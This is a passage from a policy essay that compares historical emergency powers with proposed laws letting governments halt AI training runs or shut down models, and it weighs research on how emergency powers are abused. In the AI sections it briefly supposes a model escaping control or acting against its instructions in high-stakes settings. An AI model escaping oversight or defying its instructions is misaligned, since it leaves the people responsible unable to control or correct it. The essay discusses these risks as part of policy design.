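| Who must act to change the outcome | The company, by challenging the order | The government, by proving its case |
| Cost of a false alarm | Idle chips for a week or more, with no compensation | Mostly legal fees |
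| Cost of delay if the alarm is real | Small | The model has two more days to escape |

Federal judges can issue some temporary orders within hours, occasionally without hearing the other side. Neither Stanciuc nor Hashim mentions a fast procedure like this in Anthropic's draft. Adding one would remove much of the delay, though the government would still have to meet a high standard with little evidence.

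A better design would probably combine the two routes. The secretary could stop a training run immediately, but the order would lapse after three days unless a judge extended it. Similarly, American surveillance law lets the attorney general approve emergency wiretaps in intelligence cases but requires an application to a court within seven days. A three-day pause would do a developer fairly little harm and would give a judge time to hear technical evidence. The balance is less clear for a model with millions of users, because halting it could do serious harm.

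### Objections and replies

Many critics fear that a president would use the power against a company he disliked, and the events of 2026 make this fear hard to dismiss. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, and the June export order applied to the same company. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why the government had singled it out. Any link between the two is speculation, and the June order may have had a good reason. But a shutdown power would have let a hostile administration do much more harm than a purchasing ban. The designation dispute took six months to reach a ruling, and a developer whose chips stood idle for that long could fall far behind its competitors.

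Advocates can answer that the government already acts against developers in secret and under vague laws, whereas a statute could require published reasons, a proportionate order and a quick hearing. Bullock makes roughly this argument for legislation in general. The argument is persuasive about the June order, but it supports a law with a short time limit and early court review, and the Kill Switch Act has neither. Hashim, though very critical of Anthropic's draft, sees it as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch".

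Another worry is how the state would use the hardware and models it seized. The Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on weapons and surveillance. A government that held Claude's weights and enough chips to run them would no longer need Anthropic's consent to use it that way. A power meant to keep a dangerous model out of use could then give control of it to whoever ran the government.

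The main proposals reduce this risk by providing for shutdowns without transferring ownership. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company preserves the weights itself. Sobel's amendment would let officials close premises and turn systems off, and it doesn't mention a transfer of ownership. But neither text bars the government from using what its officials find. A single clause could do that and also require the government to return the hardware to its owner once the danger had passed. Destruction, which Sanders and Casar propose, would prevent misuse more completely, but it couldn't be undone if officials were wrong about the danger.

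The triggers are also open to abuse. Under the Kill Switch Act, a loss of control can include a model acting against instructions in any "high-stakes context". Software often does things its makers did not intend, so an official looking for a pretext could find one in an ordinary fault. A threshold set in deaths or dollars is harder to stretch, but if it counts damage that has already occurred, the order comes too late, and if it counts forecast damage, somebody has to estimate figures for an event that has never happened. Green-Lowe defended his group's bill as "narrowly targeted rules and emergency backstops", but the targeting depends on how the trigger is defined, and none of the American proposals has a definition as careful as the three-part test in the British amendment.

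A British government spokesperson objected to a kill switch for AI, telling the BBC that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them abroad (quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that the switch would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in America.

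Clement-Jones claimed only that the power could stop a runaway system before it damaged national infrastructure. A British data centre might well be running the system that was attacking a British hospital, and switching off the data centre would help even if the system's developer was in California. But Smith points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own, so the power could rarely stop a dangerous training run.

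The objection is weaker in the United States, where many of the leading developers train their models. An American halt would still leave Chinese developers free to continue, and a long one could help them catch up. Sanders and Casar propose to address this with international agreements and export controls, which would take years to negotiate and enforce. A pause of a few days to investigate a specific danger would help foreign competitors very little.

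## How the cases compare on speed, abuse and oversight

The eight cases differ widely in who could read the text beforehand, what would trigger it and who could stop it. Governments have used only three of them.

| Case | Who drafted it | Who could read it beforehand | Trigger | End | Who could stop it, and how soon | Use and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEADs | Federal agencies and Justice Department lawyers | Officials | The president's signature | Unknown for the current set | Courts, after the signature | No known use |
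| Detention plan and Emergency Detention Act | The Justice Department (Portfolio) and Congress (Act) | Officials (Portfolio) and anyone (Act) | A proclamation, or a declaration after invasion, insurrection or war | No known limit in the Portfolio | Nobody quickly under the Portfolio. A hearing and an appeals court under the Act | No mass arrests. Congress repealed the Act in 1971 |
| Post-attack regulations and bills | Federal agencies | Mostly officials | An attack, an official's signature or a vote of Congress | Mostly no date | Courts and Congress, if they could meet | Never used, and many went out of date |
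| Wage, price and energy controls | Congress, then agencies | Anyone | A presidential order, usually after a finding of severe shortage for rationing | Short expiry dates for the price power | A court, which upheld the freeze after nearly ten weeks | Price freeze in 1971, then looser controls until 1974. No rationing |
| National Emergencies Act | Congress | Anyone | The president's declaration | One year, renewable without limit | Two-thirds of Congress, or courts months later | 51 emergencies active in autumn 2026 |
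| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Government and Parliament | Anyone | A minister's finding | Seven days, or 30 with Parliament's approval | Either House within a week, and courts | Never used. Ministers imposed lockdowns under other laws |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | Government and Parliament | Anyone | Cabinet's declaration | 30 days for a public order emergency | Either House, and courts 23 months later | Nine days in 2022. Two courts ruled it unlawful, and an appeal is pending |
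| Powers to halt AI | Legislators, campaigners and one developer | Mostly anyone | From a minister's finding to a judge's order | Mostly no date | A judge beforehand, or an appeal afterwards | Not enacted |

### Whether early drafting saves time

An emergency order can be late because nobody has written it, nobody has the legal authority to issue it, or the people in charge have not decided what to do. A finished draft saves only the writing time, which was often a small part of the delay.

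Canada declared an emergency 17 days after the convoy arrived in Ottawa, and cabinet issued its orders a day later. Drafting an order in advance would have saved about a day, though it might well have produced a better order. Nixon announced his price freeze exactly a year after he gained the power to impose one, and he opposed using that power for most of the year. His staff needed only a few weeks to work out the details.

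Getting legal authority can take much longer, and the time is hard to predict. Parliament passed its war powers in a day in 1939, while Congress took well over a year to pass the income tax surcharge of 1968. A standby power therefore saves the most time on measures that legislators would fight over. Skipping debate in an emergency also does the most harm on those measures, so the need for speed is a reason to hold the debate before an emergency begins.

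The time it takes to write emergency documents does matter in a nuclear attack, when the president might have only minutes and the lawyers might be dead. It also matters for complicated schemes. Nobody could have written the gasoline rationing rules in a weekend, and even the final 1980 version needed several more months of work.

An AI emergency might also unfold within hours, but an order to stop a training run is short enough that a lawyer could probably write one in an hour. Officials would lose more time finding the data centre and reaching someone who could switch off the chips.

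For most emergencies, preparing lists and contacts and rehearsing the response seem to save more time than drafting the order in advance. In the 1978 drill, the government had a PEAD for detaining enemy aliens but no list of whom to detain. The staff who ran Nixon's freeze had a signed order but had to decide afterwards whether it covered pay rises already in contracts.

### Whether ready powers invite use

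The three powers that governments have used suggest that a power is used sooner when it is easy to invoke. The price freeze and most declarations under the National Emergencies Act needed little more than a president's signature. Nixon froze prices within about a year of receiving the power, although he had not wanted it. Canada's law is much stricter, and Canadian governments went 34 years without using it before they used it once.

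The fact that these powers went unused is only weak evidence of restraint. The detention plan, the post-attack regulations and most of the known Cold War PEADs were written for a war that never came, so nobody knows whether a president would have held back. The AI proposals are not law, so nobody could have used them. Britain is the only case where an emergency plausibly occurred and ministers still did not use the power, and that was only because they used other laws with looser conditions.

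A power can also do harm while it is unused, as when the FBI visited the landlords and employers of people on its detention list.

Evidence from many countries partly supports the claim. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counted at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Where the constitution made declaring one easier, governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil. This is probably because ease matters most when the stakes are modest, and a leader who faces riots or a coup will declare an emergency however difficult the procedure is.

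Having emergency powers ready might make a crisis more likely. Rooney (2019), in *Emergency Powers in Democracies and International Conflict*, tested whether democracies with stronger emergency powers get into more international conflicts. A simple comparison could mislead, because frequent conflict may lead countries to adopt stronger powers. Rooney therefore used the level of detail in a country's constitution to predict the strength of its emergency powers, assuming that this detail has no other link to conflict. He found that stronger powers strongly predicted the start of a conflict, and that countries with those powers were much more likely to declare an emergency over one. The assumption is open to doubt, since detailed constitutions may also be newer, and new democracies may fight for other reasons.

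His dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, covers 147 constitutions from 1816 onwards. It found that greater executive discretion helped states fight domestic terrorism but also encouraged overreactions that led to more transnational attacks.

### Whether secrecy is needed

In these cases, no published draft is known to have helped an enemy or ruined a plan. Nixon's price freeze still took companies by surprise, and the false headlines about the Swiss electricity ordinances did little harm.

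This comparison is slightly unfair to the secret drafts, because governments presumably publish the texts that would be least useful to an enemy. A gasoline formula is less sensitive than the location of a president's bunker. But much of what the secret drafts contained was law, such as who may detain whom and on what grounds, and Britain and Canada publish such law.

Secrecy also changed the content of the drafts. The CIA could seek its exemption from compulsory labour without objections from outside the government. Open drafting also favoured some groups, such as the industries that won priority for fuel, but their rivals could object. For years the Justice Department could tell the FBI to disregard an act of Congress, partly because nobody outside knew that a competing plan existed.

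Outdated drafts are a poorer argument against secrecy. Several PEADs fell behind the law in the 1970s, but public statutes decay too.

The strongest practical argument for secrecy, though governments rarely make it, is that publication lets opponents defeat a plan. The House defeated Carter's published rationing plan in 1979, four years after Congress had asked for one. A secret plan would have been ready much sooner, but it would still have needed legal authority, which the government lacked when it ordered ration coupons in the winter of 1973–74.

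Canada's rule that Cabinet must show its secret orders to a parliamentary committee is a possible compromise, though nobody has tested it in a war.

### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

Bjørnskov and Voigt found in *Emergencies* that countries that grant more emergency powers lose more people in earthquakes and floods, whereas supporters of these powers hope they will reduce such deaths.

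They studied 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, including only years in which a natural disaster affected at least one citizen in a thousand. This gave 1,511 observations, each covering one country in one year. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the benefits that an emergency gives the executive: dissolving parliament, suspending rights, and seizing property or censoring the media. A separate score measured how easy it was to declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must consent and what grounds are allowed. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people affected, population, income, region, type of government and several other factors.

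The benefits score had a coefficient of 0.807 on the logarithm of deaths, with a standard error of 0.296. This means a constitution granting all the listed powers is associated with about 2.2 times as many deaths as one granting none. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.25 to 4 times, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is uncertain. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the result. The estimates for dissolving parliament and for seizing property or censoring the media were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, as was the estimate for the overall ease-of-declaration score.

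Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret this as evidence that governments misuse disasters for other ends, and they treat the relationship as causal. They checked one rival explanation, that disaster-prone countries write stronger emergency powers, and found almost no correlation between how disaster-prone a country is and how strong its powers are.

Constitutions seldom change, so the study mostly compares different countries. Its main model explains about 79 percent of the variation between countries but only about 4 percent of the variation within a country over time. The results could therefore have other explanations. For example, corrupt officials or a weak civil service could lead to both sweeping emergency clauses and badly built houses, and controlling for income and region would only partly remove that problem.

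The result was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which makes it harder to accept that the powers themselves caused deaths. If they did, most of the harm would be expected in years when governments could use them. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the clauses influence how governments behave even without a declaration. It seems at least as likely that the clauses are a sign of some other weakness in the country, but the estimates for declared emergencies are too imprecise to settle the matter.

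The score also covers only constitutions, but the American, British and Canadian powers in the eight cases come mostly from ordinary statutes or unsigned drafts. *Emergencies* cites Voigt's argument that emergency measures enacted by statute tend to become permanent, while a constitutional clause gives some assurance that they are temporary. America's 47-year-old emergency over Iran fits his claim about statutes.

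*Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt, 2021) reports that about 70 percent of countries had an emergency clause in their constitution at the end of the Second World War and about 90 percent had one by 2000. The list of permitted grounds for declaring an emergency has also kept growing.

### States of emergency and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

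The two political scientists had described their method a year earlier in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They took 54 episodes of democratic decline from the V-Dem project, which collects ratings from more than 3,000 country experts, and matched them with records of declared emergencies. After allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality, they then arrived at an estimate of 59 percent. The difference between the two figures suggests the result depends somewhat on the details of the analysis.

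Both figures describe relative risk. If a democracy normally had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75 percent increase would raise it to 3.5 percent, and most emergencies would still end without lasting damage. But when a decline did coincide with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86 percent of cases.

Turkey shows why this does not prove causation. After the failed coup of 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. Yet Tortolini (2026), in *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding*, dates the start of Turkey's democratic decline to 2011 and concludes that the emergency accelerated it. A leader who already wants more power may declare an emergency as one of many steps toward it, and a coup attempt can damage a democracy with or without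 a declared emergency.

The Israel Democracy Institute likewise dates Hungary's rapid decline to 2010, long before the pandemic gave its government a reason to rule by decree. It also describes a stream of presidential orders in India that amounted to undeclared rule by decree, which a study that counts declarations of emergency would miss.

Comparing kinds of emergency can help separate the effects of a declaration from those of the crisis itself. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, which covers consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, found that emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters were not. If declarations themselves caused the decline, it should also follow emergencies declared over floods. This suggests that the crisis or the leader's motives are the main cause, though flood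 emergencies may also be shorter and narrower. Peltz found less abuse where a country had an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government and well-designed emergency provisions, which is encouraging for laws like Canada's.

*War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) is a newer study with a stronger design. It compares countries that entered 135 conflicts after 1948 with countries that stayed at peace over the same years. The two groups had similar levels of democracy beforehand, and democracy was, if anything, improving in the countries about to enter a conflict. Once a conflict began, those countries' democracy scores fell by about 3 percent relative to the countries at peace. The gap reached 13 percent after ten years, although the median conflict lasted only three years. The decline in democracy did not make victory more likely.

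The damage was limited to some settings, including civil wars, first conflicts and wars that the government won. Benmelech and Monteiro conclude that war gives leaders a chance to take power they could not take in peacetime. This supports Lührmann and Rooney's suspicion about leaders' motives. But it also shows that a crisis can erode democracy by itself, so the crises rather than the declarations probably account for some of the 75 percent.

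Unlawful declarations are a more direct measure of abuse. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali found that 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13 percent, were unlawful. Autocracies violated their constitutions more often than democracies did, and political turmoil led to more violations than natural disasters did. Among emergencies over domestic events, unlawful declarations were more common where the constitution permitted more grounds for declaring one. This is surprising, because a government with more lawful grounds should have less need to break the rules.

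The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that better rule of law also raised the risk. Perhaps democracies have more detailed rules to break, or their leaders felt more pressure to be seen acting.

None of this research measures orders drafted in advance. It applies most to powers like those under the National Emergencies Act, and only a little to Presidential Emergency Action Documents, which are secret and which no president is known to have used.

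### Rossiter's limited dictatorship

In 1948 the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued that democracies need a temporary "constitutional dictatorship" to survive great crises, as long as it meets strict conditions. The people who will hold the power, he wrote, must not decide whether it is needed or when it should end. No government should start such a dictatorship without planning how it will end, and it should go no further than the crisis requires.

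He drew on the Roman Republic. The Senate could ask the two consuls, the chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator, but a consul could not appoint himself. A dictator served at most six months. Rome had about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none stayed beyond his term.

The National Emergencies Act does not meet Rossiter's most important condition, because the president both declares the emergency and uses the powers. Anthropic's draft bill on AI comes closer to meeting it, since a judge would decide and the Commerce Department would act.

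The best objection to copying the Roman system is that it depended on Roman politics. Consuls served for one year and shared power with a rival, so each had a reason not to create a dictator. A modern president or prime minister has spent a career reaching the top job and will not hand it to somebody else during a crisis. When the leader who declares an emergency also holds the emergency powers, Rossiter's conditions mostly depend on that leader choosing to follow them.

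### Ackerman's rising majorities

In 2004, Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed voting rules to solve this problem, with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone for one week if Congress was in session, or up to two weeks if it was not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Further two-month extensions would need 60 percent of the vote, then 70 percent, then 80 percent for each one after that.

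Suppose terrorists attack on Monday, March 1, 2027, and the president declares an emergency that day with Congress in session. If every member votes and the first extension lasts two months, the schedule would look like this.

| Deadline for the vote | Share needed in each chamber | Votes needed (House, Senate) | Opponents who could end it (House or Senate) | Extended until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
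| March 8 | Over 50% | 218, 51 | 218 or 50 | May 8 |
| May 8 | 60% | 261, 60 | 175 or 41 | July 8 |
| July 8 | 70% | 305, 70 | 131 or 31 | September 8 |
| September 8 | 80% | 348, 80 | 88 or 21 | November 8 |
| November 8, then every two months | 80% | 348, 80 | 88 or 21 | Two more months each time |

(The Senate figures ignore the vice president's casting vote.)

By September, 21 senators could end the emergency, whereas ending one over a president's veto now takes two-thirds of both chambers. Under the same rules, the 2019 border emergency would have failed at the first vote. About 55 percent of the members voting in Canada's House of Commons supported the 2022 declaration, which would have been enough for the first extension but not the next.

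The rising majorities make it harder for renewal to become a routine vote, which is a weakness of simpler reforms. Israel's parliament can renew the country's state of emergency every year by simple majority, and Israel has been under one since its founding in 1948. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how renewal there became routine. The yearly vote that the Brennan Center wants in the United States could have the same result. Ackerman also expected a president to use emergency powers more carefully if he would soon need the other party's votes.

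In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, the law professors Tribe and Gudridge (2004) objected that they could not tell which powers an emergency would grant under Ackerman's scheme, because he sometimes wrote as though it meant only preventive detention and at other times suggested a much longer list. They also thought the scheme would add nothing unless it allowed things the ordinary Constitution forbids. The nearest legal route would be for Congress to suspend habeas corpus, but that requires a rebellion or an invasion, and a terrorist attack might be neither.

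Tribe and Gudridge worried more broadly that the country would give up the law judges have developed over generations on how far rights extend in dangerous times. They saw no reason to set it aside just when people needed it.

Ackerman accepted that in the United States his scheme would probably have to be an ordinary statute. A later Congress could repeal it by simple majority, and a determined president whose party held both chambers could sign the repeal and keep using emergency powers. The higher thresholds also depend on a small group of opponents acting responsibly. In a long and genuine emergency, 88 representatives could demand almost anything in return for their votes.

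### Gross's illegal acts and later ratification

Gross (2003), by contrast, argued in *Chaos and Rules* that officials should sometimes break the law openly rather than stretch it. An official who believes that only an illegal act can protect the public may commit it, but must admit it publicly. The people, directly or through their representatives, then decide whether to approve the act or punish the official. Uncertainty about that decision should make officials hesitate, and judges would not have to twist the law to excuse the act.

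Justice Jackson had a similar fear in 1944, when the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu v. United States*. He thought the ruling would do more lasting harm than the removal itself, and compared its principle to a "loaded weapon" for later officials.

President Lincoln came close to Gross's model in July 1861. He told Congress that he had enlarged the armed forces without its approval, whether or not this was strictly legal, and that he trusted it to ratify what he had done. Modern officials prefer to claim legal authority. Truman claimed an inherent power to seize the steel mills, and the Commerce Department relied on export law to restrict Anthropic's models. The Justice Department's 1947 memorandum suggested following Gross's sequence, by suspending habeas corpus and letting Congress ratify it later, but left out his requirement that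 officials openly admit to acting outside the law.

Ackerman replied to Gross that lawlessness may be hard to contain once officials treat it as a virtue. A frightened public might ratify any illegal act, and an official who needs ratification has a reason to keep the public frightened. The people harmed by the act may also be too few or too unpopular to affect the decision.

### Posner and Vermeule's political checks

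The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that legal limits do little to restrain a modern president in an emergency, and that this matters less than lawyers suppose. In their view, legislators and judges defer to the president because they know too little and act too slowly, but he is still restrained by elections, public opinion and his need to keep the public's trust for the next emergency.

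Some of the American cases are consistent with the view that politics restrains presidents. Bush revoked his Katrina proclamation shortly before a vote that might have embarrassed him. Trump's own supporters showed little enthusiasm for the draft order on the 2026 elections, and he is not known to have signed it. But in other cases the courts stopped the president when politics had not. Truman returned the steel mills because the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure, and the 2025 tariffs lasted until the Court ruled against them.

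Political checks also need a public that knows what is happening and can vote. Voters could not punish anyone for the Security Index because they had never heard of it, and they cannot judge the PEADs. An emergency order aimed at an election would weaken this check directly. Voters are also least reliable as a check when the people affected are a small or disliked group. Benmelech and Monteiro found that conflict damaged democracy mainly in ethnically divided societies and after government victories, conditions in which a leader might be popular with most voters but dangerous to the rest.

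### Scarry's rules agreed in advance

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argued in 2011 that people can act both quickly and thoughtfully in an emergency if they do the thinking beforehand. An ordinary person who has practised resuscitation can start it within seconds because they have learned rules that experts already argued over. She also praised Switzerland's fallout shelters, which protected the whole population and not just its leaders. She mainly criticised the nuclear arsenal, which lets a president start a war without the debate in Congress that the Constitution requires.

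The PEADs meet only half of her test. Officials wrote them in advance, but nobody outside the executive branch agreed to them, and the people who would have to obey them could not practise. The Swiss electricity ordinances come much closer to meeting it, since the public could comment on them and grid companies could prepare.

One objection to drafting emergency powers in advance is that nobody can write rules for an emergency nobody foresaw. Resuscitation works the same way every time, but a blockade or an escaped AI model may not resemble the last one. In 2020 the British government had an emergency law with broad powers, but one of its ministers thought the pandemic did not fit it. Agreeing on rules can also be hard when an emergency will hurt some people more than others, and members of Congress spent years on a gasoline formula for this reason.

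Scarry's argument works best for procedure. A legislature can decide in 2026 who may stop a dangerous training run, for how many days, and which judge will hear the developer's complaint, even though it cannot yet know what such a run will look like.
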